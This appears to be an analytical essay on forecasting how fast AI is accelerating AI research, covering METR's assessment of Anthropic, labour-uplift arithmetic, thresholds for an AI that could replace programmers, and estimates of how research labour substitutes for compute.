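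Even with the internal models included, a jump could explain part of the growth. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and a new slope after it. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the new slope started ten weeks later. These are rough fits to a few points with wide error bars. They suggest some acceleration remains after allowing for the jump, but less than in METR's main analysis.

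METR based its judgement on more than the index, but readers cannot see most of the other evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and list the kinds of evidence removed. These include key intermediate measurements, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and estimates of algorithmic progress, which outsiders can measure only very roughly.

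Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could speed up other AI developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Publishing everything might not have ended the argument, since METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

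For now, readers who want to take the hidden evidence into account have to rely on METR's judgement of it. METR disclosed several facts that bear on how far to trust that judgement. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Halfway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable.

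An earlier episode shows how much a summary's wording can matter. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, a private version of that report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

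Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2, which is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has crossed this threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The index's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which is consistent with both positions.

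### What sped Anthropic up

METR subjectively estimated that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. The staff it interviewed did not agree on a figure. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought that other factors had probably contributed a lot in late 2025 and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

Hiring is one of those other factors. Of the eleven researchers the report quotes, dprkay counts two who mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest cause. Another researcher favoured a different explanation, unrelated to AI's help, which Anthropic redacted.

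In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist proposes an explanation for Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 that doesn't require automated research. OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company began training models to reason, but Anthropic's did not. Anthropic had a similar doubling in late 2025, after which its progress again followed a roughly straight line. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, which were not good enough at the time. Anthropic may therefore have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

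This fits the public data well and is compatible with METR's view of late 2025. It is harder to reconcile with METR's view of October 2026, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that view. More data could help show what caused the break. If the cause was a change of training method, progress should hold steady at its new pace or slow down. If it was AI's help with research, and that help keeps growing, progress should keep accelerating unless other inputs fall behind.

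Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI sped up Anthropic's researchers but thinks METR gave AI too much credit for the company's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but the compute companies use to test research ideas may have grown faster than before.

Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to

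L^0.55 · C^0.45

with L for research labour and C for the compute available for research. Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. They now have more ideas worth testing, so every chip used for experiments is worth more to the company. If the price of extra compute stays the same, the most profitable response is to raise C by the factor K as well. Software progress then becomes K times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of this gain and compute 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportions leaves AI with 44% and gives research compute 36%.

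Some of METR's interviews support the mechanism. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they tried far more of them. More experiments need more compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That would make sense if Anthropic could keep adding research compute.

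But Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives and has no record of how much the company added. Chips are also not available at a constant price, and a company short of them has to take them from customers or from training. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, reports his answer that AI's share could reach 80% only if the cost of an additional unit of compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling, or if Anthropic had made less than a third of the most profitable adjustment after a whole year. Tadepalli finds the second condition hard to believe of a company that depends so heavily on compute.

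Part of the dispute is over which gains to credit to AI. Suppose AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive, and Anthropic responds by increasing its research compute by the same factor. By Greenblatt's formula, the productivity gain alone would make software progress 1.7 times as fast, the extra compute alone 1.5 times, and the two together 2.5 times. If Anthropic bought the compute only because AI had made it worth buying, it would have had neither gain without AI, and METR could reasonably credit AI with both. The distinction matters to forecasters once compute is scarce, because only the 1.7-fold speedup from more productive researchers would remain.

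### From faster progress back to faster researchers

Cotra used METR's result to infer how much faster Anthropic's researchers must have become. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her inference has three steps, and each depends on a parameter that forecasters dispute.

The first step goes from overall progress to software progress. On a logarithmic scale, growth in effective compute is the sum of software growth and growth in training compute:

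g_E = g_S + g_C

If overall growth g_E doubles while training compute grows as before, software growth g_S must rise by a factor of 2 + g_C/g_S. That is 3 if software used to supply half of the growth and 2.5 if it supplied two-thirds, which matches the range of 2.5 to 3 that Cotra considers reasonable. The factor depends on the past rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. With training compute growing 3.6-fold a year, the factor is 3.2 if algorithms used to improve threefold a year and 2.6 if they improved tenfold. The calculation also holds only if the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute.

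Cotra uses a wider range of 2 to 3 for the speed-up in software progress, because both the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. Her second step is to calculate the labour uplift that would produce this speed-up. She assumes that labour and research compute matter about equally, which gives labour an exponent of 0.5. If research compute stays on its earlier path, the labour uplift must be the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9. In general, the uplift is the speed-up raised to the power of one over the exponent.

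| Software progress faster by a factor of | Labour uplift needed at exponent 0.55 | At 0.5 | At 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 7.2 |
| 2.5 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 14 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 9 | 23 |

The middle row shows how much the conclusion depends on the exponent. Suppose two forecasters agree that software progress is 2.5 times as fast as before. The one who uses an exponent of 0.55 will conclude that AI has made researchers about five times as fast, while the one who uses 0.35 will conclude about fourteen times. If the next improvement in AI doubles the labour uplift, the first will expect software progress to speed up by a further 46%, and the second by 27%.

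In her third step, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. In the past, growing staff and compute offset this and kept progress steady. When software improves faster, researchers use up the easy ideas faster, but Anthropic cannot hire faster than before. AI's contribution therefore has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of faster progress, the labour uplift may have to be about 10, but she stresses how uncertain this is.

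Kwa's equation for software progress gives a rough size for this effect. If software that used to improve threefold a year improves 2.5 times as fast for four months, it ends up 1.7 times as efficient as it would have been at the old pace. The labour uplift needed to maintain the faster pace then rises from 6.3 to about 9 with Kwa's lowest value for β, the parameter for how much harder improvements get, and to about 19 with his highest.

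Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain that staff reported on Slack. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because other reasonable values in her calculation would have given 4 or 20, and METR's 2025 trial showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up.

Kwa's July estimate is much lower than Cotra's. A labour uplift of 2.5, raised to the power 0.55, makes software progress about 1.7 times as fast. If software used to supply between half and two-thirds of overall growth, overall progress is 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. That is at the bottom of the range that would not have surprised METR, and close to the result with all developers included. Part of the gap between Kwa and Cotra may come from better models arriving between July and October, and part from AI's help with work other than code, which Kwa left out.

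To estimate labour's exponent, outsiders would need both a reliable measurement of labour uplift and a figure for how much compute Anthropic's researchers used. If software progress is 2.5 times as fast and research compute stayed on its earlier path, a labour uplift of 12 implies an exponent of 0.37. An uplift of 2.5 implies an exponent of 1, as if extra compute did nothing for research. But if Tadepalli is right that Anthropic scaled up research compute in step with AI's help, an uplift of 2.5 would produce the same progress whether labour's exponent is 0.55 or 0.35, provided that the exponents of labour and compute add up to 1.

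## The level of task length, speed-up or revenue that would show AI can replace programmers

To get a date from a trend in time horizons or uplift, a forecaster must also decide how far the trend has to go. For the Automated Coder, that means picking the time horizon, uplift or revenue at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs.

Trend data cannot establish this threshold, because no AI has yet reached the milestone and shown what level it requires. Suppose two forecasters accept all of METR's results and expect time horizons to double every four months. One thinks a time horizon of one year is enough for an Automated Coder, and the other thinks it takes 125 years. They predict identical measurements for as long as the trend lasts. They disagree only about what companies will prefer once AI reaches a one-year time horizon, so no time-horizon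 result before then can support one forecaster over the other.

Even at that point, it may be hard to tell whether AI can replace programmers. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) used a slightly different milestone, the "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. Someone could in principle test that one task at a time. The Automated Coder, however, depends on a choice between engineers and AIs that no company has to make, since it can keep both.

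### How long a task is long enough

Early in 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years of human working time to one year. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes this to "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". The AI Futures Model had meanwhile been using a median of about 125 years of human working time. Lifland wrote the rationale for that figure.

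Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes, so it could not show directly whether a one-year horizon is enough to replace programmers. Presumably Kokotajlo reasoned that if a model with such a short horizon is already this useful, full replacement will require a shorter horizon than he had thought. That is a fair inference, but someone equally impressed by the model could have kept the same threshold and concluded that METR's tasks understate what the model can do.

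How much the choice of level matters depends on how time horizons grow. The table starts from Opus 4.6's time horizon of 70 minutes and assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

| 80% time horizon required | Months if every doubling takes 4 months | Months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 43 | 27 |
| 3 years | 49 | 29 |
| 125 years | 71 | 34 |

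If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, thresholds of one year and 125 years are seven doublings, or 28 months, apart. If each doubling is quicker than the last, choosing the higher threshold delays the forecast by only seven months. The exact threshold therefore matters less to a forecaster who expects faster-than-exponential growth than to one who expects plain exponential growth. METR's data can't yet be used to tell which kind of growth is occurring, so uncertainty about growth compounds uncertainty about the threshold.

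### The same AI has several time horizons

The time horizon also depends on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) looks at software engineering (SWE) tasks that need no new ideas and have results that are easy and cheap to check. It tentatively estimates that the public models of March 2026 have a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks, if the AI may spend about as much as a person would cost. That is around 20 times as long as on METR's suite. Redwood had expected a factor of four, and it considers a factor well above 100 plausible. On tasks picked at random from the work inside AI companies, Redwood thinks the time horizon is a third to a half as long as on METR's suite.

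These ratios convert the 12 hours that METR measured for Opus 4.6 into six working weeks for easily checked tasks and four to six hours for company tasks. The longer figure is 40 to 60 times the shorter one, which is equivalent to nearly two years of progress at four months per doubling.

Redwood Research attributes this advantage to the AI's ability to write its own tests and keep working until its program passes them. The AI still makes bad decisions, but the tests expose them and it can try again. Much of the advantage disappears when the AI cannot check its own work, even if its developers could check it during training. Redwood thinks this drop in performance is much larger than the further drop on tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

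The post describes several trials with software that coordinates AI agents. Two were programming projects that might take people 3 to 30 years. After a person spent an hour or two writing guidance, the AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code quality was low and it needed reminders to keep going. Another trial asked for improvements to a piece of AI research that was already well optimised. Its results were easy to check too, but the AI made only a few days' progress, or perhaps a little over a week's. It was bad at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue.

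These are one researcher's impressions of a handful of projects, and the horizons are rough guesses, but the contrast is so large that it would remain even if the guesses were quite wrong. It matters for the threshold because little of current AI research consists purely of easily checked tasks. Internal tools and implementations of precisely specified experiments are often easy to check, but the choice of experiment isn't, and nor is the optimisation of a full-scale training run, where a check can be very expensive. AI could reach a time horizon of decades on easily checked work while the company still needed its engineers for the rest.

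The size of the gap between METR's tasks and company work is disputed. Redwood's factor of two or three is for 50% success, while Naam calculated ratios of 33 and 41 for 80% success from OpenAI's and Google's data. If an Automated Coder needs a one-year time horizon on a company's own tasks, the equivalent on METR's suite is two or three years by Redwood's ratio and more than thirty years by Naam's. At the recent pace, time horizons would take over a year to grow from the lower figure to the higher. The two comparisons also cover different models, so neither ratio safely converts one kind of time horizon into the other.

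OpenAI has set its own threshold, an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September 2026 that the company had such a system. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports figures from that November, when the company's agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. Both statements can be true, because the definition of an intern doesn't specify a success rate or a mix of tasks. For the same reason, a forecaster can't tell from such an announcement how close the AI is to replacing anyone.

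A company that replaced its engineers with AI would also care about failures that happen once in a hundred attempts. METR does not publish a 99% time horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. It expects the trend at 99% to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%. If so, the published trends would help estimate the speed of progress but not how far away the threshold is. METR also found that AI agents do substantially worse when it scores their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

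### Using uplift as the yardstick

In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* to the AI Futures Model said it was unclear "whether any finite value" of the time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. The update kept time horizons as one method and added two others, based on coding uplift and the revenue of the leading AI company. Each forecaster now gives a weight to each method, and uplift gets the most weight.

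The update explains the uplift method with a simple model that has three parameters. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity that grows is uplift minus 1. The model assumes that it doubles at regular intervals:

months to Automated Coder = D · log₂[(U* − 1) / (U − 1)]

By Kokotajlo's median estimates, uplift is 2 today, the Automated Coder arrives when uplift reaches 20, and uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

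The full AI Futures Model gives a median uplift of 32 at the Automated Coder. Its developers think the true number is lower, because the model doesn't account for using AIs to do coding tasks less efficiently than people would. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 makes the wait about 25 months. Disagreement over the threshold therefore changes the wait by less than four months, compared with 28 months for time horizons.

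The gain depends partly on which disagreements one compares. The two uplift thresholds are less than a factor of two apart and come from the same group, while the time-horizon thresholds differ by a factor of 125. A sceptic who insisted on an uplift of 100 would wait 33 months. Still, uplift is more directly connected to the milestone. If AI makes programmers 20 times as productive, a company would plausibly miss the AI more than the programmers, but nobody has a comparable intuition about AI that can do a task that takes 125 years.

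Other parameters now decide the date. The table changes one of Kokotajlo's values at a time.

| Change | Months to Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 10 months | 42 |

Kokotajlo treats a speed-up of 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. METR's second trial gave a range of 1.04 to 1.2 and probably understated the speed-up. The figure of 4 is the average in Anthropic's staff survey, and he also took into account Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for research work as a whole. The forecasts for the two extremes are 31 months apart, slightly more than those for time-horizon thresholds of one year and 125 years.

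Programmers are already using these AIs, so a well-run trial could narrow this range before the milestone arrives, whereas no trial today could show what AI will be able to do at a time horizon of 125 years. But the trials have become hard to run, and the surveys rely on people's impressions.

The evidence for the doubling time is weaker. Anthropic's surveys show uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. At that rate, uplift minus 1 would double about every two months. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lengthens this to 3.5 months because staff gave the later answers when they had Claude Mythos Preview, a model well ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that growth was slower.

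If staff exaggerate the gain from AI by the same proportion every time, the doubling time is still correct. Someone who halved both gains would put today's uplift at 2.5 instead of 4 and expect the Automated Coder one doubling later. But when uplift is close to 1, a small error in it greatly changes the number of doublings. If the early gain was 10% instead of 25%, the gain doubled 4.9 times in those seven months instead of 3.6. The doubling time is also wrong if staff exaggerate more than they used to because they have become more enthusiastic about AI.

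No one knows whether uplift minus 1 will keep doubling at a steady rate, either. The AI Futures Project expects the doubling to speed up near the end, as AI becomes able to do the last few tasks programmers still do. It could equally slow down if these tasks are much harder than the ones AI has already taken over. The data cover uplifts only up to about 4, if the surveys are right, and the forecast relies on the trend continuing to 20.

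The forecasters were somewhat reassured that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this striking because he had guessed the parameters without first working out the results. But the same person chose the threshold for each method with the same rough date for the milestone in mind, and the forecasters acknowledged that they might have favoured values that confirmed their views. Lifland had also looked at the simple model's results before setting his uplift parameters. The agreement is therefore fairly weak evidence that the guesses are right.

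Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's assessment of Anthropic implied AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. The revised model's August forecasts had given this a probability of less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's parameters. The miss shows how quickly a model can become outdated, even when its makers have just adjusted it to estimates of the present. But acceleration depends on much else besides coding uplift, so the miss doesn't show that 20 is the wrong threshold.

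### Revenue

For the revenue method, the AI Futures Project relates the annual revenue of the leading AI developer to its models' scores on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecaster extends this relation and guesses the leading developer's annual revenue when it reaches the Automated Coder.

An advantage of revenue is that companies count it carefully and have little reason to be vague about it. In February 2026, nine months after its release, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year, according to the AI Futures Project. This is evidence that customers find the tool useful, which benchmarks can't show.

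Revenue is a poor way to tell whether a company has an Automated Coder. A company can earn enormous sums by selling moderately useful AI to many customers who keep all their programmers, and it could earn little from an Automated Coder if it kept the system for its own research. Revenue also depends on prices, competition, profit margins and how much compute the company reserves for customers. The project tried to allow for these factors by assuming five- to sevenfold growth a year, although Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold.

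The revenue threshold is also a guess, and it matters more than the uplift threshold. If one forecaster sets the revenue threshold ten times higher than another, their dates for the milestone are 14 to 17 months apart at the assumed growth rates.

Revenue and uplift can also diverge. In an early check of the *AI 2027* scenario against events, the project put revenue at about 80% of the predicted level and uplift at only 17%. Revenue has since risen above the scenario's path. Somebody watching revenue alone would have thought the automation of coding was on schedule. (The project had lowered its estimate of what uplift was at the start of the scenario, which accounts for part of the shortfall.)

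### Predicting the share of research that AI does

Instead of a time-horizon threshold, Kwa's METR note uses the effective compute at which AI can do half of AI research tasks. This is the reference point of a logistic curve that relates effective compute to the fraction of these tasks AI can do. Kwa thinks the fraction was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, so the reference point is close to the present and researchers have some chance of measuring it.

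Kwa's curve turns out to be closely related to the AI Futures Project's simple uplift model. The factor 1/(1 − f) by which automation multiplies labour in his model is the uplift U. Therefore

U − 1 = f / (1 − f) = (E / E₅₀)^v

where E is effective compute, E₅₀ is its value when f is 50%, and v sets the steepness of the curve. When effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals, exactly as in the three-parameter model. An uplift of 2 corresponds to 50% automation, 20 to 95% and 32 to about 97%.

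The two forecasts differ mainly in speed. In Kwa's forecast, software efficiency is growing fivefold a year in early 2026 and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute is growing 13-fold a year. With his range for v, uplift minus 1 then doubles every 5 to 14 months. Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months is at the fast end of that range. Kwa's forecast also covers all of AI research, much of which is harder to automate than coding, which is a reason to expect his doublings to take longer.

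The threshold matters again if doublings are slow. Going from 95% to 99% automation takes 2.4 doublings, which is a year if each doubling takes five months and nearly three years if each takes fourteen. Kwa's curve never reaches 100%, so he has to pick a lower percentage, and he picks 99%. The curve in the full AI Futures Model levels off at 105%, which guarantees that AI eventually does all the coding, but Kwa calls that number somewhat arbitrary.

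Kwa also tried to test the 125-year threshold using the share of research tasks that AI can do. He assumed this share was at most 20% at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, which corresponds to an uplift of 1.6. If the curve continued, AI would be doing 95% of research by the time its time horizon reached about 14 years. The AI Futures Project replied that there was too little evidence about uplift, or about the shape of its trend, to support such a conclusion. It also corrected the uplift figure, which Kwa had taken from its website, from 1.6 to 1.8. With that correction, the same arithmetic gives a time horizon of about one year instead of 14. The difference between 1.6 and 1.8 is well within the error of any uplift estimate so far.

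Kwa suggests that researchers use records of people working with coding agents to judge which tasks the AI completed and how hard they were. They could also repeat uplift trials every few months, or test older models on the tasks people now give newer ones. These measurements would establish where the curve is today and how steeply it is rising. They would be weaker evidence of whether the curve keeps the same shape at its upper end, since the last tasks AI learns to do may be unlike the earlier ones.

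Anthropic has published a chart of how much of its research and development AI does at each of several levels of automation. Lifland and colleagues extended the chart to estimate that AI will be able to replace a company's researchers in late 2027. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the share of work AI does doesn't support conclusions of this kind. He says that within the past year, many companies reached the point where AI writes nearly all their code, and they still need software engineers. They release new versions moderately faster, but the benefit to users remains unclear.

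Narayanan expects the same to happen with research. Once people understand some work well enough to specify it as a task, they can give it to AI, but someone still has to do the work between tasks, which is hard to write down. The highest level on Anthropic's chart, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, is still at 0%, and he predicts no sudden change even if every task reaches it. Companies reached near-total AI coding too recently to prove him right, and they may not have reorganised yet. But if he is right, f could approach 100% for every task on the list while the company was still unwilling to lose its engineers.

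## Whether research labour can make up for scarce compute

A company whose AI could do all of its research would have far more researchers than it could hire, but no more chips for experiments. How much this would speed up its research depends on how well labour can substitute for compute. Researchers with time to spare can design experiments more carefully, run them at a smaller size and stop the unpromising ones early, but they still have to train a network to find out whether an idea works.

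Economists measure how easily labour can replace compute with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute gets 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one becomes a bottleneck. Forecasters often use ρ = (σ − 1)/σ instead, which is positive for substitutes, negative for complements and zero when σ is 1.

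### A ceiling on the pace of research

If σ is the same for every mix of inputs, and doubling both inputs doubles the pace of research, then

Y = [a · C^ρ + (1 − a) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of research, C the compute available for experiments and L the research labour, all relative to today. At today's mix of compute and labour, 1% more compute makes research a% faster, where a is the compute share. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes C^a · L^(1−a), the kind of equation that Greenblatt and Kwa use.

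Suppose a, the weight on compute, is one-half, compute stays at 1 and labour rises a hundredfold. At ρ = 0, research becomes ten times as fast, the square root of 100. At ρ = −0.4, the labour term L^ρ falls from 1 to 0.16, the weighted sum of the two terms is 0.58, and research becomes only 3.9 times as fast. Adding more labour shrinks the labour term towards zero, but the weighted compute term stays at 0.5, so research can never exceed 0.5^(−2.5), or 5.7, times today's pace. For any negative ρ, the ceiling is a^(1/ρ).

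| ρ | σ | Pace with 100 times the labour | With a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 6.8 | 46 | 102 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The AI Futures Model has a median ρ of −0.15 and a plausible range that includes 0, according to Kwa's note for METR. Kwa uses 0. Lifland told him that 0 seemed wrong because unlimited compute would then produce unlimited progress even with a fixed number of researchers. Kwa finds that less absurd, and he expects the ratio of labour to compute to change by only 10 to 100 times in the years his model covers. The table shows a fairly small gap between the two values in that range. With 100 times the labour, the pace is 6.8 if ρ is −0.15 and 10 if ρ is 0. With a million times the labour, it is 46 and 1,000 respectively. The choice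 of ρ therefore has little effect on when AI takes over research but a large effect on what happens afterwards.

The compute share, *a*, gets less attention than ρ but matters about as much. A company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to its share, so spending is a guide to the compute share. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries. If the compute share is two-thirds instead of one-half, the ceiling on the speed-up from extra labour at ρ = −0.2 drops from 32 to 7.6. Even at ρ = 0, a compute share of two-thirds means that a hundred times the labour makes research only 4.6 times as fast.

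### Four laboratories and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for AI research itself. They collected headcounts, wages, compute prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 yearly observations. They assumed that each company picks the cheapest mix of people and compute for the amount of research it wants to do. In that case

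ln(C/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p the price of compute. If a company's compute per researcher rises steeply as compute gets cheaper, it must find the two easy to exchange, and σ is the slope.

The estimated slope was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. At that value, a company would use about six times as much compute per researcher if the price of compute halved relative to wages. Labour and compute would be strong substitutes, so scarce compute would not cap research output.

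Their second version replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, on the assumption that experiments have to grow as models do. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

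The same history can give a σ above or below 1, depending on whether researchers' other input is measured as compute or as near-frontier experiments. In a hypothetical example, compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. A company now employs ten times as many people and uses 1,000 times as much compute, both for research and for its largest training run. Compute per researcher has risen a hundredfold after a tenfold fall in price, so σ is 2. But each near-frontier experiment also uses 1,000 times as much compute, so the company can run only as many as before. Experiments per researcher have fallen to a tenth, while the price of each has risen a hundredfold relative to wages, so σ is one-half.

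In Whitfill and Wu's model, a software intelligence explosion is possible if σ is above 1, depending on the returns to research. A σ below 1 rules one out unless new ideas become easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible. The possibility of an explosion therefore depends heavily on whether researchers need compute in general or experiments of near-frontier size.

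The first version is based on better data. But if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the slope. Instead, the slope fell from 2.58 to about zero. This is evidence against the first version, but it doesn't show that the second is correct, because adding a variable can also make a wrong equation worse.

The second version is weakest on research compute, for which Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures. They assumed it was one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. As they acknowledge, this assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the data can't show how companies respond when that number changes. The ratio is also doubtful, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went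 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. An error in the ratio wouldn't affect the estimate of σ if it were the same every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

The first estimate is sensitive to the choice of data and method. It drops to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10, when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices in another way. They describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 and the first estimate is above it. An estimate of 0.89 corresponds to a ρ of −0.12, close to the AI Futures Model's value.

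### Labour and compute grew together

The main difficulty is that AI companies expanded labour and compute at the same time, which better bookkeeping would not change. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips 3.3-fold. If labour grows 2.5-fold a year and compute 3.3-fold for three years, with a compute share of one-half, the formula makes research 23 times as fast when σ is 0.71, 24 times when it is 1 and 25 times when it is 2.58. No existing measure of algorithmic progress could detect such small differences. If labour instead grew a hundredfold and compute stayed fixed, the same three values would make research 3.9, 10 and 35 times as fast.

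Whitfill and Wu used prices so that they wouldn't have to measure research output, but prices also followed a steady trend. Compute kept getting cheaper relative to wages while companies scaled up their training runs, so anything else that changed steadily over the decade could have raised compute per researcher and biased the estimate of σ. Better tools, for example, might let each researcher use more chips and so earn a higher wage, which would look like substitution. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for this by using local wages for skilled workers in general, which AI research should hardly affect. The estimates changed only slightly, to 2.77 and 0.13.

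Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex algorithms. In that case, software progress might slow down without hardware improvements. But the growing workforce could explain the software gains just as well. The dispute over how much of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from AI has the same problem, because research compute may have grown along with AI's help.

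### What factories can say about AI research

Epoch AI had no estimate for AI research, so it used one from US manufacturing. In a blog post that Davidson quotes, it cites a 2014 paper by the economists Oberfield and Raval, who put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in that sector at 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI argued that with complementarity this strong, a software-only acceleration would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a paper about labour markets in developing economies, gives 0.5 to 0.7 for the 2021 version of the estimate and cautions that it concerns traditional capital, not AI.

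Davidson replied in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He had heard that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which with equal shares means ceilings between about 2 and 100. He thinks most of these ceilings are too low for AI. AI developers can run smaller experiments, an option with no equivalent in a washing-machine factory with unlimited staff, and they would gain much more than the factory from improving every step of their process. AI can also improve by several routes, such as better data or better software around the model, and researchers can pick whichever needs the least compute.

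His most interesting argument is that compute matters only because experiments need it, and they need less of it as algorithms improve. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability on the same chips. Automated research would then increase the number of experiments as well as the amount of research labour, so there would no longer be a fixed input to impose a ceiling.

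A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version, and that better algorithms don't make more of them possible if frontier models grow too. Davidson responds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen considerably over ten years, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the supply of compute. If these experiments were a bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

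This is strong evidence against a σ near zero, because hiring could not then have made up for the missing experiments. It is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, which lets a growing workforce compensate in part. The record of algorithmic progress is also too imprecise to rule out a slowdown, and some of that progress may have come from innovations that save more compute in larger training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats such innovations as a separate compute bottleneck.

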